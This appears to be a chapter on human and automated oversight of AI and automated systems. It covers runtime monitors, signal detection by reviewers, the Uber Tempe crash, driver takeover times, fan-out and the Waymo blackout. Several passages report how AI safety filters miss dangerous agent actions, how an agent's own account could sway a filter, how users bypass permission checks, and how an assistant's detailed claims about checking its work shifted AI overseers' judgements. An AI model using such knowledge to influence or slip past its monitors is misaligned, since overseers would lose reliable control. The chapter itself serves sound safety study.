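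The AI controller is a poor choice for enforcing the chlorine limit, because a fault in the controller may be the reason for the high dose. Engineers instead add a separate monitor and a basic backup controller, an arrangement called a Simplex architecture or run-time assurance. Once a minute, the monitor compares the chlorine reading with a fixed threshold. If the reading is too high, it disconnects the AI controller and connects the backup, which follows a simple dosing rule. The monitor is small enough for engineers to check it against every case it could meet, which they can't do for a complex learning system. They don't need to prove that the AI controller always behaves well, as long as the monitor switches in time and the backup works.

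The monitor needs up to 1 minute to detect the problem and the plant needs 3 to react, so its response time is 4 minutes. For the ordinary fault, the formula gives

4.0 − (0.1 × 4) = 3.6

If the chlorine rises at the fastest credible rate, the reading goes from the alarm level of 2.8 to the monitor's threshold of 3.6 in 8 minutes. The monitor switches within the next minute, just as the guardian would be acting. If the chlorine rises more slowly, she has time to deal with it before the monitor switches. Engineers would lower the threshold to 3.0 to cover the stuck valve as well.

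A machine can enforce a limit well if a sensor can measure it, people have settled the value in advance, and the same response is safe every time the system reaches it. The last condition matters because, if the monitor simply stopped the dosing pump to prevent an overdose, it would send out untreated water. In a comparable case, the *§ 53.740* rules in eCFR allow reactors to vary their output with demand from the grid if an automatic system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safety.

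Other limits depend on circumstances that sensors can't measure. A timer can deactivate a weapon after 10 minutes, and a position sensor can keep it inside an area, but a person has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. At the water plant, a machine can keep the chlorine below 4.0, but a person should decide whether to keep supplying weakly disinfected water when firefighters need the pressure. Capability thresholds for frontier AI models also require human judgement, because developers have to interpret test results to tell whether a model has crossed one.

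### Layers of protection

With the monitor in place, the plant has a series of defences, which engineers call layers of protection:

| Chlorine (mg/L) | Line | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Everyday target | The controller adjusts the dose every minute |
| 2.5 | Operating limit | Software blocks any higher target |
| 2.8 | Alarm point | The guardian investigates and intervenes |
| 3.6 | Monitor's threshold | The backup controller takes over the pump |
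| 4.0 | Risk boundary | The people responsible no longer accept the risk |

If the layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply. Suppose the plant has five faults a year that take the chlorine past the operating limit. With the earlier figures, the guardian notices 80 per cent of faults and corrects 90 per cent of those in time, so she misses 28 per cent. Let the monitor fail once in every hundred faults. Then

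5 × 0.28 × 0.01 = 0.014

faults a year reach the boundary, or roughly one in 70 years.

The calculation is badly wrong if the layers share a part. Suppose the guardian's screen and the monitor use the same sensor, and in one fault out of twenty that sensor is stuck at a normal reading. Neither layer then responds, and these faults alone reach the boundary about once every four years. The plant would gain far more from a second sensor than from a better monitor. Rasmussen's model also suggests that the 70-year figure will fall over time, as people skip tests and put up with a broken device because the others still work.

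### Situations that nobody foresaw

One objection is that people set limits for the problems they can imagine, while serious accidents often involve ones they did not foresee. Rasmussen lends this some support, arguing that the people who write instructions cannot anticipate all the local conditions of the work, and that in practice workers never follow rules to the letter. Civil servants can even strike by following the rules exactly.

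The objection is strongest against rules that prescribe a sequence of actions. A limit on an outcome needs much less foresight. The boundary of 4.0 applies whether the chlorine rises because of a stuck valve, a software update or a cause that no engineer has thought of. The objection applies more to the alarm point, which assumes a fastest credible rate of increase that an unforeseen fault could exceed. Limits on operating conditions let people stop relying on the machine when conditions become unfamiliar, even if they don't know what would go wrong. But someone has to notice the change, and the list of conditions may omit the one that matters.

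Regulators can also leave the details to people closer to the hazard. Rasmussen describes a US rule that requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, without prescribing how. He notes that detailed regulations typically took 6 to 10 years to write, which is too slow for fast-changing technology. The emergency exception for reactors gives similar discretion to the person on shift.

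None of this helps if the harm involves something nobody measures. Suppose a factory upstream spills a chemical that is poisonous at low doses but doesn't affect chlorine. The reading stays at 1.0, so the alarm stays silent and the monitor doesn't switch. The guardian's only warning may be a phone call about dead fish. She needs written authority to stop the supply on that evidence alone, even though every reading is within its limits. Exceeding a limit can reasonably require a senior colleague's approval, as it does at a reactor, but requiring it for a precautionary stop would delay her when she knows least about the danger.

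## Noticing that a limit is near

The alarm at 2.8 milligrams per litre sounds only after the chlorine has risen. The guardian could gain time by watching the controller's individual actions, such as a sudden cut in the dose on a quiet night. But the controller makes 480 changes in a shift, nearly all harmless, and she would have to pick out the few that aren't.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

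Psychologists study this kind of task with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for errors in the output of AI systems. Each of the controller's actions is either dangerous or harmless, and the guardian either responds or lets it pass, which gives four outcomes:

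- Hit: the action is dangerous and she responds.
- Miss: the action is dangerous and she lets it pass.
- False alarm: the action is harmless and she responds.
- Correct rejection: the action is harmless and she lets it pass.

The hit rate is the share of dangerous actions the guardian catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions she treats as dangerous.

Langer and colleagues separate two factors that affect these rates. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell errors from correct output. Response bias is how readily she reports an error from the same evidence. A nervous guardian who stops the controller at every odd reading will catch more dangerous actions than a calm colleague, but she may be no better at telling them from safe ones.

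The usual measure of sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A guardian with a 90 per cent hit rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has a d′ of about 2.9. If she becomes more cautious, both rates rise and d′ stays the same. To raise d′ she needs better information or more skill.

### Why most warnings are false

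The controller makes about 10,000 changes in a week. Suppose that 10 of them are dangerous, and that a warning system on the guardian's screen has the rates just given. Then

10 × 0.90 = 9 true warnings

9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5 false warnings

She gets about 508 warnings, of which 9 (under 2 per cent) are real. The warning system isn't especially poor, but harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces hundreds of false warnings. Catching every dangerous action would raise the share of real warnings only to 2 per cent. This example assumes ten dangerous actions a week, far more than the five faults a year assumed earlier for the plant. At five a year, about one warning in 5,800 would be real.

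Even a warning with a 1.8 per cent chance of being real is well worth checking if a check costs €5 of the guardian's time and a missed bad dose costs €50,000. But she gets about 24 warnings a shift, and at 4 minutes each they take up a fifth of it. She also learns, correctly, that almost every warning is false, so she is unlikely to check the fiftieth as carefully as the first.

Engineers can reduce the number of warnings by raising the threshold, but they lose hits. This table keeps d′ at 2.9 and moves only the threshold, on the standard assumption that the evidence for harmless and dangerous actions follows two bell curves of equal width:

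| Threshold | Dangerous actions caught, out of 10 | False warnings a week | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.8 | 1,998 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% |
| High | 6.4 | 50 | 11% |

The high threshold gives the guardian a much quieter week, and more than a third of the dangerous actions go through without a warning.

### Letting a machine filter first

So far the guardian has treated every warning as a reason to act. Suppose instead that she examines only the 508 actions the warning system flags, and judges them with the same 90 and 5 per cent rates. She then intervenes about 33 times a week, and 8 of those interventions are right. The chance that an intervention is right rises from under 2 per cent to about 24 per cent. But the plant now misses 1.9 dangerous actions a week instead of 1, and nobody looks at the other 9,500 actions. The calculation also assumes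 that her errors are independent of the warning system's, which is doubtful if both depend on the same sensor.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a filter of this kind in its AI coding agent. The filter has two stages that check what the agent is about to do. First, a fast model gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. On its own, it blocks 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. A slower stage then reasons about the actions the first stage flagged. Together, the two stages block 0.4 per cent of harmless actions but miss 17 per cent of dangerous ones.

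At those rates, the water plant's 10,000 actions would produce about 860 warnings after the fast stage and 48 after both. About one in six of the 48 would be real, and the plant would miss one more dangerous action a week than with the fast stage alone. The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

### What automation leaves for people to do

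The filter also changes the guardian's work. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, yet they leave people to watch the machine and to do whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The person's remaining tasks are therefore rare and difficult.

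Skill needs practice, however, and automation leaves the guardian with less of it. A guardian who used to set the chlorine dose by hand all day had a feel for how the river behaved. If she now sets it only twice a year, when the controller has failed, probably in a storm, she does so without that feel. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first generation of supervisors can rely on skills they learned before automation, which their successors will never have learned. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the most investment in training.

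Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the dosing pump develops a slow leak. The controller keeps the chlorine reading at 1.0 by running the pump faster each day, from 40 per cent of full speed to 45, then 50. After 12 days the pump is at full speed and the reading starts to fall. A guardian who watched only the chlorine reading would have seen nothing wrong until then, but she would have noticed the fault in the first week if she had watched the pump speed.

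Bainbridge's paper argues from experience in process industries and doesn't measure how fast skills decay. The evidence on attention is more direct. In experiments in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. They add that employers can make this worse, for instance by setting productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI output quickly.

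Even an alert guardian can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. EU law requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it. She may follow the machine's bad advice, or assume that nothing is wrong because no alarm has sounded. The second error is more likely at the plant, because the controller is almost always right and the water is usually safe when there is no alarm.

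### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. In the terms used here, she was the guardian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data and from a camera facing the driver. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

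| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
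| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour (63 kilometres an hour). The software never classified her as a pedestrian because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road.

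The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

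Uber had removed several of the other defences. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because both radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise one set of commands over another. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. The car's own braking avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

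Uber had also cut the test crew from two people to one. Streetsblog USA, citing Bloomberg, reports that this happened five months before the crash. The company had video of its drivers but rarely reviewed it.

Uber programmed the car to wait one second before braking because the company worried that it would brake hard for hazards that weren't there. During that second, the software could check the hazard and the driver could take over. Uber relied on her to catch what the software missed, but when the second began, the system didn't alert her that it was having difficulty.

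An earlier alert alone couldn't have solved the problem, and the driver had to be watching the road. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had warned her that the system was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. If she had responded as quickly to an alert about Herzberg and then braked as hard as the police found the car could, she would have needed the alert about 4 seconds before impact to stop in time. At that point the system had detected something but placed it outside the car's path. A car that alerted its driver to every such object would do so almost constantly on a city street.

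The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Fox News reported that her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the show played. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, notes that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and questions whether anyone in the driver's position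 could reasonably respond instantly.

### Do people improve on the machine?

The broadest evidence on how well people perform this role comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI. It compared the person and machine together with whichever did better alone. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) reports that the combinations did worse on average, by a Hedges' g of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, so if the better party alone averaged 70 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the combination would average about 67.7.

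The average conceals large differences:

- On tasks that involved making a decision, the combinations lost ground (g = −0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, they gained.
- When people were better than the AI alone, adding the AI helped (g = 0.46).
- When the AI was better than people alone, adding people hurt (g = −0.54).

The last result is a problem for human guardians, because companies usually automate a task once the machine does it better. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Many of the combinations in these experiments would not meet that standard.

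Still, average performance is an incomplete measure of a guardian's value. A guardian who leaves 9,990 harmless doses alone and stops 8 of the 10 dangerous ones barely changes the average but prevents most of the harm. The meta-analysis gives her a good reason not to adjust routine doses, which the controller handles better than she does. It is less relevant when she has information the controller lacks, such as the phone call about dead fish.

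A more recent experiment suggests why combinations of people and AI disappoint. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people check facts online with the help of AI predictions. The participants gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. Trusting machines too much is therefore only part of the problem. People can also undervalue a machine's information and still stop looking for themselves, so they do very little to check a prediction that is confident but wrong.

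### Approving what an AI agent does

Programmers who use AI coding agents make this kind of judgement many times a day. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's engineers found that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

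A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of them. Measuring attention requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request partway through each coding session with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for.

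They caught the dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic filter caught 89 per cent of the same commands.

The filter missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, about 5 per cent. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the filter's. The commands that got past the filter were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a tired reviewer behind a good filter adds less protection than one would expect from multiplying their failure rates.

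Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published the results when it made the filter the default for most individual and team plans. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes could not damage their own code, so they might be more careful at work. But data from real use support the same conclusion. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

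Users give more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. Park and colleagues found something similar when they applied their seven stages of supervision to discussions among developers on Reddit. The developers tried to keep the agent's behaviour in line with what they wanted, to enforce quality beyond finishing the task, and to keep understanding the agent's work. To do this, they concentrated on planning, gave some of the checking to other agents, and turned repeated guidance into reusable instructions. People who post on Reddit may not be typical, but reviewing a plan is a sensible use of limited attention, because one plan covers many later actions. However, reviewing the plan can't protect against an agent that departs from it, which the permission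 requests were meant to catch.

### Testing the remedies

Better cues directly improve the guardian's sensitivity. Gaube and colleagues set out three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the person must be able to detect it, and she must interpret it correctly. The water plant's screen fails the first condition if it shows chlorine but not pump speed. On the evening of the fire, the third condition fails because a steady chlorine reading looks reassuring. Showing chlorine concentration multiplied by contact time would have made the weaker disinfection obvious. Such cues help most with faults that designers can anticipate.

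Sending fewer alerts helps if the plant removes false ones by improving the warning system. If it simply raises the alert threshold, it misses more real problems, as the earlier table shows. It is safer to group alerts, for example by combining ten warnings about the same drifting sensor into one. In Tempe, Uber's system withheld an alert for a second, which shows the danger of suppressing an alert altogether when a person is the main defence.

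Gaube and colleagues conclude that neither explanations nor transparency guarantees that people will understand a system or intervene reliably. An explanation may also wrongly persuade the person checking it. Anthropic's engineers left the agent's own account of its actions out of the input to their filter, which is also an AI model, because they didn't want that account to sway the filter toward a bad decision. When they included the agent's messages and the results of its tools, the filter did worse on their test set of dangerous actions.

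Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a different problem when they used five AI models as overseers. The models had to accept or reject an assistant's restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The researchers kept the recommendations and the evidence the same, and varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work. With results pooled across the models, detection of bad recommendations stayed at 99 per cent or above. But as the claims became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58 per cent of good recommendations to rejecting 96 per cent. The claims had lowered its threshold for rejection without making it better at finding errors.

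Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described removed much but not all of this effect. Two of the five models hardly changed. The errors were easy to find because the evidence was always visible, and people may react differently from models. Still, the experiment shows why anyone testing an overseer, human or machine, should report false alarms separately from hits.

Rotation shortens each person's spell of watching. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study suggests that this could help, although testers who saw more requests may have differed in other ways. At best, rotation lets people perform as well as they do when fresh, and 17 per cent is still poor. Each change of shift also brings in someone who hasn't seen what happened in the last few hours.

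Adding a second person has a similar drawback. If two guardians each notice 80 per cent of faults and work independently, together they would notice 96 per cent, but people who share a screen may each assume that the other is watching. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between its two official overseers. After the crash, Uber brought back the second crew member and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time, which the NTSB considered a start.

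Planted test errors let an organisation find out whether these measures work. The water plant has only five serious faults a year, so it would take many years to tell a guardian who notices 80 per cent of them from one who notices 60 per cent. With 20 simulated faults a month, the manager could estimate the guardian's hit rate to within about 5 percentage points in a year. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine.

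Tests also make problems less rare, which may help people stay alert, but Anthropic's experiment measured attention without trying to improve it. Guardians can come to assume that any strange reading is a drill, so simulated faults have to look exactly like real ones. They must also never affect the water. As soon as the guardian responds, the screen should show that it was a test, before she disconnects a working controller.

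## Stepping in and reaching a safe state

When the chlorine rises to 2.8 milligrams per litre, the alarm goes off, and the guardian has 7 minutes to notice and judge the problem and another 2 to act. A safety protocol settles as much as possible beforehand, so that she doesn't spend those minutes finding out what she is allowed to do.

### The parts of a safety protocol

For an alarm about too much chlorine, the water plant's protocol might look like this (the figures are again invented):

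1. Trigger: the chlorine reading reaches 2.8.
2. Decision-maker: the guardian named on the rota. If she hasn't acknowledged the alarm, the technician on duty decides.
3. Permitted actions: disconnect the controller, set the dose by hand up to the operating limit, or close the valve that lets water out to the town. Neither person may change the alarm point.
4. Deadline: 7 minutes after the alarm sounds.
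5. Default: if nobody has decided by then, the backup controller takes over the pump. A decision to keep watching counts as a decision.
6. Safe state: the backup controller holds the chlorine at 1.0.
7. Restart: the AI controller stays disconnected until someone has found the cause and a second person agrees that it is fixed.

The deadline covers slow faults that the independent monitor would take a long time to detect. If a fault raises the chlorine reading by 0.02 a minute, the reading takes 40 minutes to reach the monitor's threshold of 3.6. With the deadline, the backup takes over after 7 minutes, when the reading is 2.94.

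The alarm has to reach the guardian and the deputy at the same time. If it reaches the technician, as deputy, only after the guardian has left it unanswered for 3 minutes, he needs the same 7 minutes to notice and judge it. He then decides at minute 10, which is too late for the fastest fault. The protocol also has to specify which of them decides, because otherwise each may leave it to the other.

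The right safe state depends on the fault. The backup controller can correct a bad dose, but it can't protect the town if a poisonous chemical has entered the river. In that case the guardian closes the outlet valve, and the town draws on a reservoir holding 6,000 cubic metres of treated water. At the normal rate of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, this lasts six hours, but on the evening of the fire it would have lasted three. The protocol should state how long each safe state lasts and what people do when it runs out, such as telling households to use bottled water.

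Restarting needs care because everyone wants the plant back to normal, and the reading looks fine because the backup controller is holding it there. That reading doesn't show whether the AI controller is working. To check, engineers can run the AI controller for a few hours without connecting it to the pump, and compare the doses it would have set with the backup's. A US reactor that has exceeded a safety limit also needs the regulator's permission to restart.

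### Ignoring, overriding, reversing and stopping

Under the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system should be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system. These are different powers, and each is sometimes impossible to use.

When the controller only recommended doses, the guardian could ignore an output by not acting on it. Now that the controller operates the pump itself, doing nothing lets the new dose go through.

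An operator overrides a machine by replacing its output with her own. This requires a working control and a machine that leaves her correction in place. The water controller resets the dose every minute, so if she types in a new dose without first disconnecting the controller, her correction lasts at most 60 seconds. She also can't override an action that ends before she sees it.

Reversing means undoing an action afterwards. If the overdosed water is still in the treatment tank, the guardian can drain it. Once households have drunk it, she can't undo the overdose. Some actions are reversible only with preparation. For example, a programmer can restore a file that a coding agent deleted if somebody kept a copy.

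The guardian can stop the machine altogether without knowing what has gone wrong. But stopping is dangerous when people depend on the machine to keep working. Stopping the dosing pump sends out untreated water, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind.

If an action is irreversible and stopping is dangerous, the guardian's best chance to intervene is before the machine acts. She may then have to take over while it is still running. Researchers have studied such takeovers most closely in cars.

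### Handing a car back to its driver

Takeover time is the time between a car's alert to take over and the driver's first deliberate action. Researchers often define that action as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. In the slowest case, drivers had a 60-second countdown.

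Holding a phone or other device added about 1.3 seconds to drivers' takeover time. Drivers' second takeover in an experiment was about one second faster than their first. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one.

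These averages may make drivers look more reliable than they are. Studies usually left out participants who never responded, and many tested the same people repeatedly, which gave them practice. But only five studies used a real car, and simulators could make drivers look less reliable, since people may respond less urgently when they know they can't be hurt.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews newer work and cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. They took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half of Zhang and colleagues' figure. If most of the drivers were test drivers, who are paid to watch the road, ordinary customers would probably be slower.

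A quick takeover isn't necessarily a good one, because a driver can turn the wheel by 2 degrees without having understood the traffic around her. When drivers have very little time, they respond quickly but often brake or steer too hard. Liang and colleagues therefore look at the "takeover buffer", the time left after the driver has taken control. If the car gives 7 seconds' warning and she takes control after 2.7, the buffer is 4.3 seconds. A negative buffer means she wasn't ready when the automation reached its limit.

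Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over, but one of the studies that established this figure found that drivers still understood the situation poorly. The studies in the review recommend 5 to 15 seconds, roughly two to five times the average takeover time. If the warning comes much earlier, a driver who sees no problem ahead may dismiss it as a false alarm.

Averages also hide the slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a bell curve, about 7 per cent would need more than 7 seconds. Some of them could probably have hurried, because the test wasn't urgent. But takeover times usually have a longer tail of slow responses than a bell curve.

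In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up and switched modes sooner, but awareness added little to the explanation of how soon they made a deliberate response. A camera that checks whether a driver has looked up therefore can't confirm that she is ready to drive.

The guardian at the water plant has far more time, but she can make the same mistake. If she disconnects the controller 30 seconds after an alarm, she has taken over quickly but may set the wrong dose because she hasn't noticed that the water flow has doubled.

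### When the driver doesn't respond

A driver who has fallen asleep or become ill may never take over. The fallback is what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't finish the trip.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car to be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond properly to a request to take over. The car must also switch off whatever the driver is watching on its built-in screens as soon as it makes that request, but a phone can still distract the driver.

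A stopped car still carries some risk. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but the car has to change lanes to get there. If the fault is in the sensors that watch the neighbouring lane, stopping in the current lane may be the better choice.

Fully driverless vehicles can't rely on a driver, so European Union type-approval rules exempt them from needing systems that check whether a driver is available. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared testing method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). People can still help these vehicles remotely, but one person may have to help several.

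### How many machines can one person guard?

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. If each interaction takes 5 minutes and she can then leave the robot alone for 25, it needs 5 minutes in every 30, or a sixth of her time. She can therefore handle at most six robots. In general,

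fan-out = (time a person can leave a machine alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

and here 25 ÷ 5 + 1 = 6.

Olsen and Goodrich expect the real number to be lower, because a person who takes on more robots has to remember what each one was doing, which makes every interaction take more effort. Olsen and Goodrich also define the time a robot can be left alone by how long it stays effective. A guardian needs to know how long it stays safe, since a robot can keep working efficiently while it heads towards an accident.

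Later researchers have changed the inputs. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, base their equation on how long a robot stays active. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, report that their model is more accurate than the earlier ones in common use, which rely on how long a person can neglect a robot.

Fan-out is a poor guide to how long a machine has to wait for help. Suppose a guardian at a water company oversees several identical plants from one control room. Each plant raises 2 requests an hour, and she takes 5 minutes on average to deal with one. These figures give a fan-out of six plants, but she could guard that many only if no request arrived while she was dealing with another.

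If requests arrive at random, some come while she is busy and have to wait. Handling times vary too. On the standard assumption that they follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long),

mean time to resolution = average handling time ÷ (1 − share of time she is busy)

With two plants she is busy a third of the time, so a request takes 5 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 7.5 minutes on average, including the wait. The alarm point leaves only 7 minutes to notice and judge a problem.

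| Plants | Share of time busy | Mean time to resolution | Requests that take over 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 6 minutes | 31% |
| 2 | 33% | 7.5 minutes | 39% |
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 30 minutes | 79% |
| 6 | 100% | Keeps growing | Eventually almost all |

With two plants, the guardian is free for two-thirds of her shift, but her average response time is already too long. A manager who looks only at how busy she is will probably give her a third plant. An acceptable average isn't enough either, because even with one plant, almost a third of requests take too long.

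The results depend on how much handling times vary. If every request took exactly 5 minutes, the mean would fall to 6.25 minutes for two plants and 17.5 for five. The company could also have two guardians share ten plants instead of giving them five each. Under the original assumptions, this would cut the mean from 30 minutes to about 16, but both guardians would have to know all ten plants. Handling alarms before routine questions also helps, although the routine questions then wait longer.

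None of this helps much when the requests have a common cause. If a storm muddies the river upstream of all five plants, they may all raise a request at once. If each request takes 5 minutes, the guardian resolves only one within 7 minutes and finishes the last after 25.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Occasionally, a car also requests confirmation from Waymo before it crosses.

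According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests. The requests backed up, and the delays added to congestion on already jammed streets. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

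Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a team can answer 60 requests an hour and normally receives 40. If an outage raises demand to 120 an hour, the backlog grows by 60 an hour. After two hours, 120 requests are waiting, and a car that asks for help then will wait two hours for an answer.

Stopping may be reasonable when one car can't handle a situation, but many stopped cars can block a city. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Staff might have to move particular cars first to free the rest, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. The fleet as a whole therefore needs a safe state. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

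Waymo describes the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early deployment that it is now adapting to a larger fleet. It is giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". That seems sensible, since the cars already have a rule for dark junctions. But the company's account omits how many requests arrived, how many people were answering them, and how often those people corrected a car. Without the last figure, outsiders can't tell how much safety the checks added.

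The change also applies only to power cuts. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could simultaneously put out traffic lights, damage roads and cut the phone network that remote staff depend on.

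### Defaults when nobody answers

Any system that waits for people needs a rule for when they don't answer. The machine can either do nothing until a person agrees ("stop unless approved") or go ahead until a person objects ("continue unless stopped").

A rough way to choose a default is to compare the expected cost of each option. Suppose the controller requests approval for an unusual dose and nobody answers. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the dose is dangerous, and a bad dose costs €50,000, going ahead has an expected cost of €1,000. Keeping the previous dose for another hour costs perhaps €20, so the controller should wait. If the only way to wait were to cut off the town's water at a cost of €30,000, it should go ahead. This comparison works badly for deaths and other permanent harm, because an average leaves out the value of being able to change one's mind later.

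A "stop unless approved" default suits irreversible actions that can wait, such as deleting records, transferring a large sum or firing a weapon. But people can approve actions without checking them. With reviewers like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the default mostly just delays the action.

"Continue unless stopped" suits services that people depend on from minute to minute, such as disinfecting water or running a hospital ventilator. It works when harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice. The danger is that a guardian who has fainted looks the same as one who consents. Train builders deal with this by making the driver hold down a pedal or press a button at intervals, and the train brakes if she doesn't.

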